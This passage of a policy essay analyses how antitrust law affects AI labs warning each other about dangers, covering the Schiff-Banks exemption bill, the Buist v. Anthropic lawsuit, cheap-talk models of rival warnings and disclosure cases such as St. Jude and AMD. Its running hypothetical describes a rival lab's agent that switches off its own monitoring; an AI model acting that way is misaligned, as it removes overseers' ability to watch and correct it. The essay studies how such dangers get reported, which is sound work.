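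The Act may also lapse soon. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that another stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Most lawmakers involved seem to agree, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without a provision limiting how the government can press social media companies to restrict speech.

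Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing during this period, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. AI labs are mostly in the same position as those new organisations, because they are still building their sharing arrangements.

### Guidelines, review letters and other routes

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In them, the agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to an agreement reasonably necessary for a genuine joint project, even if courts might otherwise condemn it outright. They also described "safety zones" in which they would normally leave companies alone. One applied when the partners had no more than 20% of the market between them, and another when at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. The six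 members of the Frontier Model Forum almost certainly exceed the 20% limit, and Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs much.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines partly because they didn't deal with technologies such as AI, and put nothing in their place. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should say. RAND, the Law Reform Institute and several other groups asked them to cover AI security or safety. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November the experts on the Chamber's panel still said guidance would be useful.

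Labs can't count on sympathy from enforcers in the meantime. In September, FTC Chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubts concerned agreements to limit AI development, which are much riskier than warnings, but a cautious lawyer who has to decide quickly may not draw that distinction.

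A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. These procedures often take months, too long to help with a single warning. But the labs could ask in advance for a letter about a standing procedure that sets out who may contact whom, what a warning may contain and which subjects are off limits. The Justice Department issued a similar letter in 2000, telling the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no plans to challenge the institute's programme for exchanging cybersecurity information. A letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, though it might make a judge more sympathetic to the labs.

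The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research that companies do under a contract. If the companies notify the agencies, a private plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. The Act covers testing and the exchange of research information, so the contract that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly signed to test each other's models might have qualified. It excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, and it doesn't help a lab that happens to find a danger in a rival's model and has no contract with the maker.

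Lab A might find it safest to tell the government. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that petition officials from antitrust liability, even when they hope to hurt a competitor, unless the petition is a sham. Knowingly false statements may also lose the protection. *Allied Tube* established that lobbying a private standards body doesn't get the same protection. A government hub therefore has a legal advantage over an industry association, at least for the lab that sends the warning.

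Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Courts accept such arrangements only if the state sets out a clear policy and actively supervises what the companies do, so California, for instance, would need officials who could review the labs' decisions.

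### Europe and Britain

EU law is stricter about some exchanges and more open to some defences. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. A single disclosure of future plans can break the law, because courts presume that a competitor who receives it and stays in the market will use it. Lab A should be even more careful about disclosing launch dates in Europe. The same article exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A separate EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. A warning about a flaw fits easily with these rules, but a joint delay would have difficulty meeting all the conditions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed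 with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, so labs shouldn't expect EU regulators to accept a joint slowdown easily.

Britain's Competition Act 1998 has a similar ban and similar exemptions. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance for competitors who want to cooperate on environmental sustainability, and invited companies to discuss their plans with it informally. That would be a good model for guidance on AI safety, which the 2023 guidance doesn't cover.

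### Whether lawyers really stop researchers from talking

Much of the evidence that antitrust fears keep AI companies from talking to each other comes from the companies and their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which would all benefit from looser rules. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on safety coordination in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action. Meserole, who runs the Forum, gave more specific evidence when he testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation.

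The rest comes mostly from people who want to change the law. Just Security's article reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. It was written by people who had developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of a 2026 bill that would protect such collaboration. The article also quotes the Institute for Law & AI, which argued in 2024 that risk-averse legal teams were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication" between ordinary employees. That was a prediction, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the following year. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that those tests may have covered only released models because the companies feared regulators,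 but this is a guess. The companies could equally have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret.

The agencies' 2014 finding is better evidence, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much people feared them. It concerned ordinary cybersecurity, but lawyers advising AI labs have to apply the same Sherman Act. A researcher who needs a lawyer's approval before calling a rival may well sometimes not bother, even if the lawyer would eventually have agreed.

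Some practising lawyers think the labs are being too cautious. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead, who favours reform, also thinks that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The labs have exchanged jailbreaks, and Amazon warned Anthropic about Fable 5 without waiting for a new law. Antitrust law probably does discourage labs from discussing joint delays, and it may slow simpler messages. There is much less evidence that it has stopped a lab from telling a competitor about a flaw in the competitor's model.

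## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, would let AI companies share information about certain dangers without breaking antitrust law. This would remove much of the remaining legal doubt about warnings. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or restrict their models, which is far more contentious. Lab A needs only permission to share information to tell Lab B about its agent. Permission to slow down would matter if the two labs then wanted to withdraw their agents together. Most opponents of an exemption worry about companies slowing down together, and few have objected to warnings.

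### What the bill would allow

Both permissions apply only to six kinds of risk:

- Theft, distillation, development or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens US national security.
- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
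- A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, monitor, control or shut down an AI system, including through deceptive or evasive behaviour.
- AI that improves itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
- Weakness against unauthorised access or use, if it creates a substantial risk of any of those dangers or serves one of the four countries.

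An agent that switches off its own monitoring fits the bill's clause on oversight very well. The bill most clearly helps labs warn each other about misaligned behaviour like this, because the Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't mention misaligned behaviour by name and lawyers disagree about how much of it the 2015 cybersecurity law covers.

The list still omits much that a lab might want to report. For example, a warning that a model encouraged self-harm or defamed people would normally fall outside all six categories. Sharing the warning would probably be legal anyway, but Lab A's lawyers could not rely on the new law.

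To qualify for the exemption, a company must share information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the definition allows an "insubstantial part" of what the company does to serve other purposes. If sued, the company must prove that it more likely than not met both requirements. A company that receives information loses the exemption if it uses the information for any other purpose or lacks reasonable internal controls against such use.

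Companies that want to agree on a delay must also first write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop either kind of cooperation if the companies can't prove their good faith and purpose. Even if they do, the court could stop the cooperation if the Attorney General shows that the companies' actions will probably increase the covered risks overall. This might happen if two careful labs paused and a careless one took their customers.

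The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret and could use it only in connection with such an injunction. This wording seems to stop the department from passing the notice to officials who work on AI safety. Two labs could therefore tell the government in writing that their agents are dangerous without the notice reaching anyone who could warn the agents' users.

### The bill applied to Lab A and Lab B

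| What happens | Relevant test | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On Friday, Lab A sends its logs and offers to help rerun the test | Good faith and exclusive purpose | Exempt, if Lab A can prove that it wasn't also trying to spoil Lab B's launch |
| Lab B passes the logs to its sales team | Limits on use | Lab B loses the exemption, but Lab A keeps it |
| On Saturday, Lab A says that its own next model has the same fault | Covered risk, which includes AI still in development | Exempt |
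| Lab A adds that the model won't launch before March | Exclusive purpose | Doubtful |
| On Sunday, both labs agree to withdraw their agents | Prior notice and exclusive purpose | Exempt only if they notify the Justice Department first, and perhaps not even then |
| Labs A, C and D agree to stop using Lab B's agent | Ban on boycotts | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the exemption would cover sharing the March launch date, because the new bill, unlike the 2015 law, doesn't explicitly exclude exchanges about future competitive planning. Lab A could argue that Lab B needs the date to plan a joint repair, but a court might find that a launch date is mainly commercial information. Lab A can avoid the problem by leaving the date out.

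Lab B's executive proposed Sunday's agreement because each lab feared losing customers to the other. That fear is the main reason labs would need an agreement, since a lab that didn't mind losing customers could withdraw its agent alone. But it is also a commercial motive, and a court could decide that it was more than an insubstantial part of the deal. If Congress wants to allow joint delays, it should say whether a company may take part because it fears losing business by acting alone.

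Whether the bill allows a boycott is unclear because its ban on boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the clause on sharing. The clause on delays also covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI, so three labs could notify the Justice Department and then argue that the bill lets them jointly refuse to use a competitor's product. The sponsors clearly don't intend this, since *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes boycotts as explicitly prohibited. The exclusive-purpose test would stop the most cynical attempts, but Congress would do better to close the gap.

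### Ten days of changes, then little visible progress

Schiff and Banks first tried to add the exemption to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints their amendment, which the Senate set aside for possible later debate. It would have let companies exchange information to coordinate strategies for a delay. Their separate bill, ten days later, would let companies "enter into agreements" to delay, a clearer and broader permission. The senators also moved theft by foreign countries from fifth to first in the list of risks and added distillation to it.

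The sponsors have promoted the bill mostly as a defence against China. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, begins with Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions the most disputed part of the bill, which is that American companies could agree to delay a model. The summary says companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and similar limits.

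Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that they later lost it in negotiations. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the effort in the House. AIP's science-policy tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists only the Senate bill's introduction in July, and neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January 2027.

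### The supporters' case

The most detailed defence of the bill is a Just Security article by writers from the Law Reform Institute who advised the sponsors. They argue that researchers sometimes find a danger that affects several companies' models and need to talk to each other before an attacker finds it too. Antitrust advice depends on the details of each case, so a busy researcher may not bother to ask for it. Start-ups have even less money and time for lawyers. A statute could let a company's lawyers approve a whole type of conversation in advance.

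The authors would welcome guidance from the agencies, but don't think it would be enough, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. They point out that Congress passed the 2015 law only 20 months after the agencies issued their statement on cybersecurity. They concede that the law may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, and say its main benefit was certainty. This modest case for permission to share is believable because it doesn't depend on showing that warnings are illegal now. Felstead also favours reform, despite seeing little legal risk in such exchanges.

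Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, gave perhaps the best reason to pass the sharing clause even if it changes little. Gandhi said in the press release from Senator Jim Banks's office that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The record of American banks suggests that many companies will stay silent anyway, but outsiders would know that antitrust law wasn't the reason.

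The case for joint delays is that a company that spends an extra month testing its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A recent executive order calls for labs to give the government 30 days to examine a new frontier model before release. A Just Security article suggests that several labs might allow more time, but only if their rivals waited too. An agreement to wait could count as an illegal restriction on output. The article calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could abuse the bill, given the burden of proof, the notice and the possibility of an injunction. That seems too confident while the ban on boycotts doesn't clearly apply to delays.

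Google is the only frontier lab among the supporters quoted in the press release. The others range from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Many of them talk about Chinese espionage, and none explicitly defends an agreement between American labs to slow down, so their support is better evidence of agreement about sharing than about delays.

### What the opponents object to

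The Trump administration has taken different positions on the two permissions. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. But when AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, the administration called the request "moat-digging", as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out, and the administration was accusing the largest companies of wanting to use safety to protect their lead.

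Law360 reported that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He, too, had limits on development in mind. The companies could answer that regulation may take years and that an agreement would protect people in the meantime. But he has a point, because companies that have agreed on comfortable limits can tell Congress that it no longer needs to impose strict ones.

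Some opponents of an exemption would still allow labs to discuss safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but proposes its own way of structuring the talks until Washington provides better leadership. Law professor Zephyr Teachout goes further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), writing that collusion "isn't needed for companies to share safety information". If she is right, a lab can warn a rival about danger in its model without any new law.

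Teachout's main argument is that liability pushes companies to make safer products. Companies have to pay for the harm they cause, so investors avoid products that seem likely to cause expensive harm. She fears that AI companies could form a cartel that escapes this pressure. She also wants many parties to be able to enforce the law, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, in case the industry gains control of the federal regulator.

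The Schiff-Banks bill would leave product-liability law alone, so someone hurt by Lab B's agent could still sue. But a joint standard could indirectly weaken such lawsuits. Plaintiffs often have to show that a safer design was possible, and a competitor's safer product is good evidence of that. If every lab had agreed on the same safeguards, that evidence would be harder to find. A warning helps plaintiffs, because it leaves a record that the maker was told of a danger it could have fixed.

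In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts about competing AI firms that agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". It did not ask about warnings. Of the seven answers it quoted, four opposed an exemption but favoured guidance from the agencies, two opposed an exemption without calling for guidance, and one called for either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

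One panellist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies can change outdated guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. Supporters of the bill can cite that same flexibility as a reason for a law, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines in 2024 and have yet to replace them. One panellist who rejected an exemption still admitted that going without one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk". A warning that helps a competitor fix its product is a good example of such conduct, so some of these experts might well have answered differently if the Chamber had asked about that kind of warning.

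### Buist v. Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

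The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They are seeking triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

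The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements. They don't have internal emails or confidential witnesses, and they don't claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation was a remark by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that the company's cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind was already weeks old.

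The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether any of this amounts to an agreement. Several executives can think AI should develop more slowly without promising each other to act on it. The public statements the plaintiffs rely on don't seem to include a specific delay that each company accepted. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies because it shows that three of them were talking privately, but they could have been discussing safety tests or emergency contacts. The plaintiffs also have to show that without an agreement they would have had better models for their money, which will be hard to measure.

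Even a weak case can frighten a company if the possible damages are large enough. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and a jury decides that slower progress made a year of it worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $12, or $36 after tripling, so damages would be $36 million for every million subscribers. But the court would first have to let the plaintiffs represent the other subscribers, which it had not done as of the 3 October update to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

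For labs that merely talk, the most worrying part of the dispute is how the plaintiffs use requests for legal permission. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs also say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption. Still, a lawyer who sees a request for clarity used as evidence of guilt may advise the next client neither to ask nor to talk.

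Lab A's warning looks very different from the alleged agreement, because it concerns one fault in one product and leaves the remedy to Lab B. But if *Buist* survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal records, which might include warnings between the labs. A warning that said "we should all hold off until this is fixed" would look bad in court. Labs should therefore keep their warnings separate from any discussion of the industry's pace, and preferably have different people handle the two.

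The Schiff-Banks bill might not protect future coordination of the kind the plaintiffs allege. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they coordinated, and a shared belief that AI is moving too fast may not count as a "specific" risk. Congress is also unlikely to support a broader exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

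### When a warning leads to a pause

A warning can lead to a pause without any agreement between the labs. Lab B may withdraw its agent after reading the logs, and Labs C and D may do the same when they find the fault in theirs. It is harder if all of them have the fault and none will withdraw first. When the fault is this serious, the labs have a reasonable argument for acting together.

A pause prompted by a warning can be much narrower than a general slowdown. The labs could suspend only the agents' ability to change their own monitoring, and lift the suspension for each agent once an independent tester had run that agent on 300 new tasks without a shutdown. A lab could resume as soon as it fixed its own agent, without waiting for slower rivals. These limits would also make it easier to show that the pause served safety, although the pause would still be risky under present law.

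The bill's requirement to name a specific risk favours pauses of this kind, but it has no similar requirement about when they must end. A government order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless officials renewed it. It seems odd to let private competitors restrict their models for longer than the government could. Congress could also make joint pauses expire after 45 days and require a new notice and new test results for any extension.

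### Guidance, a ruling or a review letter

Congress could settle most of the question about warnings by passing the sharing clause alone. The administration, Ferguson and Hawley have objected to slowdowns or collusion, and Teachout thinks companies can already share safety information. Splitting the bill would disappoint people who want joint delays, but it would stop the dispute over delays from holding up a much less controversial change.

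The Justice Department and the FTC could also act without Congress. Their replacement for the withdrawn guidelines could include an example in which one lab sends another evidence of a flaw, offers to help with testing, and lets the other lab decide what to do about its product. Company lawyers could then use that example to reassure executives who are nervous about antitrust risk.

A ruling in *Buist* would probably settle less. If the court dismissed the case because public statements of support aren't an agreement, labs would learn little about how the law treats private messages. A ruling for the plaintiffs would be about a slowdown, so lawyers would still have to guess how much of its reasoning applied to warnings.

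The labs' best option is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a standing warning scheme. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panellists thought such a letter "well suited to the issue", and another asked the agencies to answer promptly. A favourable letter would also test how much antitrust law deters warnings. If labs had one and still sent each other few warnings, they would have to look to their own incentives for an explanation.

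## Whether a rival's warning can be believed

A favourable letter from the Justice Department would make it safer for Lab A to send its warning, but Lab B would still have to believe it. Lab B's staff know that Lab A will win customers if Lab B withdraws its agent. They may suspect a strategic false report, which is a warning that the sender knows is false or exaggerated but sends to gain a competitive advantage. If they wrongly dismiss the warning, they will ignore a real danger. If Lab A expects them to dismiss it, Lab A may not send it at all. Each of these failures makes the others more likely. For example, a lab that has fallen for one false warning will doubt the next true one.

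Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier lab sent a rival a deliberately false warning, so the best evidence comes from economic theory and from other industries, where people have tried to profit by reporting flaws in somebody else's product.

### Why words alone carry little information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a different response. The sender can't credibly give an exact figure, because if the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would have a reason to inflate them. The sender can credibly say only that the truth lies within some range. These ranges can be narrow, and the receiver can learn a lot, when the two sides want nearly the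 same response. As their preferences diverge, the ranges widen until a single one covers every possibility and the message conveys no information.

A simple version of the model shows how quickly the information disappears. Suppose a danger is equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 1. Lab B wants its response to match the severity, and Lab A always wants that response to be 0.1 stronger. Lab A can say "minor" or "serious", and switches from the first to the second at severity x. Lab B responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is x/2 for "minor" and (1 + x)/2 for "serious". At severity x, Lab A must be indifferent between the two words, so the response it wants there, x + 0.1, must be halfway between Lab B's two responses, which gives x = 0.3.

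Lab A therefore calls any danger above 0.3 "serious". Lab B responds to every such warning with a strength of 0.65, which is too strong for a danger of 0.4 and too weak for one of 0.9. A third word wouldn't help, because Lab A would have a reason to misuse it. If Lab A wanted a response 0.25 stronger than Lab B did, the threshold x would fall to zero, so Lab A would call every danger "serious" and Lab B would learn nothing from the word.

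Lying usually has a downside for the sender, though, such as the risk of a fine or the work of forging records. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The sender still exaggerates almost always. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, which is unfair to a sender who tells the plain truth. The worst dangers are also the hardest to tell apart, because senders describe them all in the same alarming words. As the penalty for lying grows, senders exaggerate less and their messages come close to the truth.

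Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models where the sender can withhold information but not falsify it. In those models the receiver tends to learn the whole truth, because the receiver assumes the worst about a sender who stays silent. A used-car buyer reasons this way about a seller who refuses an inspection. But Lab B can't conclude anything from Lab A's silence, since it usually doesn't know whether Lab A has tested its agent. Lab A can also send genuine logs and leave out others that make the agent look better.

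### A model of two labs in a race

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system that gives them evidence of danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. The project can make a lab lose its position in the race, and each lab may suspect that the other's evidence overstates the risk.

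The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Fear of falling behind leads both labs to set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to trigger joint action. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab loses 10 by running the safety project, which saves it from a harm of 50. With no rival, the lab should act once the risk exceeds 20%. If it would also lose 15 in competitive position by acting alone, it should wait until the risk exceeds 50%. If a warning then convinces both labs that the risk is 40%, neither will act, although both would be better off acting together.

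In this example the labs believe the warning completely, so better evidence wouldn't help them. Each would need assurance that the other would act too, which could come from a government order or the kind of joint pause that antitrust law makes risky. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of the race. It predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the labs much unless it changed their payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make them liable for the harm they cause.

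The ICML paper's second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by selecting evidence that makes a warning look more severe. Suppose Lab A had really run 2,000 tasks and sent the logs of only 200, including all 12 shutdowns. Every log would be genuine, but the failure rate in the batch would be 6%, compared with 0.6% across all the tasks. If Lab B thinks Lab A might do this, it will discount the logs even when Lab A has sent everything. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

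Both results depend on the assumption that the labs are racing and that each has evidence the other can't see. These assumptions fit a general warning about AI risk better than they fit Lab A's message. To heed a general warning, both labs would have to slow down over something that neither can easily test. Lab A wants one repair to one product, and Lab B can test that product more thoroughly than anyone else. But the conflict of interest is greater, because only Lab B would have to pay for the repair.

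The paper also assesses whether labs could game current early warning systems. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, taken from a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that schemes against its developers.

Officials who receive a warning may be as suspicious as a rival. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted a New York legislator on tech companies' long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

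### How often a warning would be right

A rough calculation shows how much damage strategic reports could do. Suppose Lab A examines 1,000 of its competitors' models, of which 50 (5%) are seriously dangerous. It finds and reports 90% of those, giving 45 true warnings. If Lab A is honest, it also raises false alarms about 5% of the 950 safe models, because tests go wrong. If it exaggerates when that suits it, the false alarm rate rises to 25%. An independent tester checks the exaggerating lab's warnings and confirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

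| | Honest lab | Exaggerating lab | Exaggerating lab, after a test confirms the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True warnings | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
| False warnings | 47.5 | 237.5 | 11.9 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 49% | 16% | 77% |
| What Lab B should do | Act | Ignore it | Act |

Lab B should act when the chance that the warning is right exceeds the loss from acting divided by the harm that acting would avert. With a loss of 10 and a harm of 50, the threshold is 20%. An honest rival's warning is wrong slightly more often than right, but its chance of being right is still well above 20%. The threshold is this low because missing a real danger is five times as bad as responding to a false alarm. The exaggerating lab's warning falls below the threshold, so Lab B would be right to ignore it but would then miss all 45 real dangers.

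These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the answer. With these numbers, Lab B should stop acting on warnings once the false alarm rate passes about 19%. If 10% of new agents had a serious danger instead of 5%, even the exaggerating lab's warnings would be right 29% of the time, and Lab B should act on them. Lab B could also take a smaller step first, such as stopping the agent from changing its own monitoring. If this meant a loss of only 2 and averted a harm of 40, the threshold for acting would fall to 5%, and Lab B could do it before deciding whether it trusted Lab A.

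Without a test, Lab B does best to ignore the exaggerating lab, and suffers 2,250 in harm over the 1,000 examinations. With a test, it spends about 524 acting on confirmed warnings and suffers 225 in harm from true warnings that the test misses. Testing therefore saves about 1,500 over some 280 warnings, so each test is worth up to about 5, or half the cost of acting. A warning that fails the test has only a 2% chance of being right, so Lab B can safely ignore it.

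### Reports from people with something to gain

On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report claiming that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, based on research by MedSec, a security start-up. The two firms disclosed that they would profit if St. Jude's shares fell. St. Jude had no prior notice, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back* (2016). Lincoln Daily News reported that St. Jude's shares dropped by as much as 10% that day and closed 5% down.

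Within a week, researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed the report and called it inconclusive. They could produce the same error messages on a device with no security problem. In *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, Pressman (2016) reports that their leader, Kevin Fu, compared the mistake to blaming hackers when you have forgotten to plug in your keyboard. But Fu was careful not to call the report false. St. Jude said that Muddy Waters had analysed outdated software, and sued both firms on 7 September.

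That looked like a strategic false report, but the devices did have flaws. In January 2017 St. Jude confirmed one that MedSec had found in the home transmitter that sends a patient's heart data to the company. The transmitter and the company's website didn't check each other's identity, so a skilled attacker could tamper with their messages. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10 and notes that an outside security firm had verified the fix. In August the company, by then part of Abbott, also patched pacemaker flaws that MedSec had found, as CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) records. The recall for that patch covered 465,000 pacemakers (Morris, *465,000 Pacemakers Recalled on Hacking Fears*, 2017). When St. Jude confirmed the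 first flaw, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of no patient it had harmed, Fortune (2017) reported.

St. Jude had also received an earlier warning, in April 2014, from an outside firm that it had hired to do a security assessment and that had no reason to hurt it. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) found that St. Jude had failed to carry the results accurately into its own risk ratings. Those ratings were acceptable, although the assessment had identified several risks that the company wasn't controlling adequately. So a company can discount a warning without suspecting its source. After Muddy Waters went public, St. Jude began releasing a fix within 104 days. The FDA criticised that effort too, because the company hadn't confirmed a full investigation of the cause.

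If St. Jude had judged the short sellers' report only by their motives, it would have left a serious flaw in place. Still, the case doesn't show that short sellers make good safety inspectors. Their first evidence was poor, and they frightened patients before any fix existed.

In a similar case, on 12 March 2018, the Israeli security company CTS-Labs told the chipmaker AMD about 13 flaws in its processors. It went public less than 24 hours later instead of waiting the usual 90 days (Cutress, 2018, *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*). A short seller published an attack on AMD the same day, and CTS-Labs had acknowledged that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. Cutress raised questions about the firm's background and intentions in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, but nobody disputed the flaws for long.

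Unlike Muddy Waters, CTS-Labs had sent its full technical report and working attack code to another security firm, Trail of Bits, the week before. The firm had advised CTS-Labs to disclose the flaws through a coordinator. Its *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the code worked, and AMD soon confirmed the flaws too.

AMD and CTS-Labs then disagreed about how severe the flaws were. AMD said that an attacker would first need administrator access, and promised fixes within weeks, according to AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (2018). CTS-Labs replied that AMD was playing the flaws down and that some fixes would probably take months. PC Gamer noted in *AMD downplays the severity of recent security allegations related to Ryzen* that someone with administrator access already controls the system, and that CTS-Labs admitted it could have handled the disclosure better.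 Trail of Bits left it to AMD to assess the impact. An outside test had quickly confirmed the flaws, but the two sides still disagreed about how much they mattered, much as Amazon and Anthropic did over Fable 5.

False reports can also come from people with no strategic motive. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and from 2019 its small team paid people who found security flaws in it. By July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of incoming reports were AI-written junk. Only about 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. Most senders had nothing against curl and just hoped to be paid, but the team had to read every report in case it was true. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

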